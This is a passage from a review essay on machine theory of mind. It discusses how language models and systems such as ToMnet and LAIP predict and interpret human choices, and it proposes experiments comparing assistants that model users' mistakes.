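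*LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) comes closer to testing what models expect of people. Kim gave 28 models a game in which each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone is perfectly rational and knows that everyone else is, they all choose 0. Of the 28 models, 21 expected less rationality from opponents they believed were human than from other AI models. The median guess among these 21 was 20 against humans and 0 against AIs.

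Kim designed this as a test of self-awareness, but the guesses also show how well the models predict people. In earlier experiments, people most often guessed between 22 and 33. If the average falls in that range, the winning number is between about 15 and 22, so 20 is a good guess. These models did not treat people as perfectly rational. But the game is famous, so their guesses may come from memorized accounts of how people play it rather than from a general model of human thinking.

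Newer models also avoid some of the errors that people make as observers. *The Curse of Knowledge in Language Models* (Yongsatianchot, 2026) repeated a false-belief experiment in which knowing where an object is affects people's guesses about where someone else will look for it. GPT-5 showed no such effect and gave the correct answer a probability of almost 100%. Its answers are therefore a better guide to what the observed person believes, but a worse guide to what a human observer would conclude.

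Training on human choices can make predictions more realistic. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) cites a model trained on responses from past social-science experiments, whose answers matched the distribution of human responses 36% better than the original model's. The improvement may not carry over to new tasks. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), Centaur, a language model trained on human behaviour in psychology experiments, performed near chance on a task that involved gathering evidence before choosing, while people gathered evidence almost optimally.

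### Learning to predict actors from examples

A machine can also learn to predict behaviour without a built-in assumption that actors are rational. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network called ToMnet that does this. One part summarises how an actor behaved in the past, a second summarises what the actor has done so far in the current task, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the actor will do next.

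The actors were computer programs moving around small grids with walls and coloured objects. In one experiment, some could not see the grid, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet trained on 120 of these actors and then predicted the behaviour of 120 new ones. Without either summary, the typical probability it gave to an actor's actual next move was 33%, compared with 20% for random guessing among the five possible moves. With both summaries, it was 48%.

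ToMnet also learned about mistakes that nobody had described to it. Among actors without memory, it distinguished two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls to the left and one that followed them to the right. In a version of the false-belief test, an actor saw the object it wanted and walked away, and the object sometimes moved. ToMnet had access to the whole grid, but it predicted that an actor who had not seen the move would return to the object's old location. It learned this even when no objects had moved during its training.

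The disadvantage is that training takes so much data. Most of the experiments used 32 million examples (2 million batches of 16), and nobody could collect that many examples of people's choices labelled with their true goals. Jara-Ettinger calculates that an infant learning in the same way would need almost 175,000 labelled examples a day to infer goals as well as a six-month-old does. The comparison is a little unfair to ToMnet, which started with no knowledge of any kind and, once trained, could adapt to a new actor after seeing a single path.

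Rabinowitz and colleagues also did not test ToMnet on people. In a simple task with competent actors, they could easily read an actor's favourite object from the network's summary of the actor's past behaviour. But if an actor regularly picked up something it did not want, a network trained only to predict behaviour would not need to represent what the actor wanted separately from its mistake. To get ToMnet to output actors' beliefs, the researchers had to train it on the actors' own reports of those beliefs. A version that inferred human goals would need similar information about what people want.

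### Combining language models with inverse planning

In ordinary inverse planning, a researcher must list in advance what an actor might want and do. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes a system, LAIP, that uses a language model for this instead. The model suggests possible preferences and estimates how likely each action would be under each one. A separate calculation then applies Bayes' rule.

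They tested it with a version of the food-truck story. Someone is looking for lunch in a building with a Chinese, a Mexican and a Japanese restaurant. He can see from the start that the Chinese one is open, but he walks past the Mexican one, which is also open, until he can see the Japanese one. Then he goes back and eats Chinese food. If the Japanese restaurant was closed, he probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it was open, his walk doesn't fit any strong preference, and he may have chosen at random or not be picky.

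GPT-4o generated 20 explanations, which every method then used. The table shows how much probability each method assigned to the explanations the researchers considered best.

| Method | Japanese restaurant closed: the correct ranking | Japanese restaurant open: three explanations with no strong preference |
|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 11.9% | 28.6% |
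| ReAct, a general reasoning method | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion, a method that reviews its own answers | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, answering directly | 1.2% | 12.6% |
| Equal probability for every explanation | 5% | 15% |

When GPT-4o answered directly, it did worse than it would have by treating all the explanations as equally likely. ReAct and Reflexion became more confident that the man preferred Chinese food, which he ended up eating. LAIP avoided this error by considering what he could have known at each step. But these results come from one path with two endings and ten runs of each method, and a newer language model might need less help. The researchers also worked out the best answers by assuming that the man acted rationally, so the test favors methods that interpret his actions as rational.

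LAIP's estimates of what someone would do come from a language model, so any tendency of that model to overestimate people's rationality affects the calculation through those estimates. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) describes a related system, LIRAS, in which a language model builds a new model of the actor for each situation. By design, LIRAS still assumes that people's beliefs fit what they see and that their actions are efficient.

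These systems could also consider mistakes, because they describe explanations in words. One of GPT-4o's 20 explanations was that the man would choose at random, and another system could add that he had forgotten his wallet or changed his mind. ToMnet can learn only the kinds of mistakes that its training actors make, but it learns from behaviour how common they are, while LAIP has to rely on the language model's estimates. Their scores are not comparable, since ToMnet predicted the moves of artificial actors and LAIP explained the walk of an imaginary one.

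### Which model suits which purpose

To predict behaviour, a machine should model how people choose. A business that wants to know how many customers will buy insurance needs to know how they respond to risk, not how other people would interpret their choices. Neural networks trained on many real choices are the natural tool, provided that the new choices resemble those in the training data.

A machine that follows instructions, gestures or other deliberate signals should model how people interpret them. A person who says "the big cat" has already thought about how a listener will understand the phrase. The machine may also need to check whether the person expects it to understand as much as a human would.

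To help people, a machine needs to model both how they choose and how people interpret choices. To help Priya, it has to predict that she will miss her deadline and recognise that she doesn't want to work in a hotel. More data about her deadlines would improve the prediction, but Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no amount of behaviour alone can establish that the late work is a mistake. The machine also needs normative assumptions, and human interpretation is one source of them. For example, Priya's friends assume that people don't go on holiday to write reports, although this could be wrong about her.

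It is less clear how a machine should act when human observers would misjudge the person. Researchers could start by filling the gap in Liu and colleagues' study. They could ask people to predict others' choices between a sample of the same gambles and to say what those choices reveal about the choosers, then give current language models both tasks. If people predicted much better than the models, copying human interpretation more closely would also make a machine's predictions of behaviour more accurate. If people made the same errors as the models, the machine would need one model to predict choices and another to interpret them as people do.

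Researchers could then compare two assistants that help people plan several weeks of work. One would interpret its users' choices as other people do, and the other would correct for biases it had learned from many real choices. Afterwards, the users would say which changes to their plans they were glad of and which requests the assistant had misunderstood. If the second assistant prevented more missed deadlines but misunderstood more requests, a machine should use the first assistant's model when a person is addressing it and the second's otherwise. If the first did just as well with deadlines, ordinary human judgement about other people's mistakes would be good enough for this kind of help.
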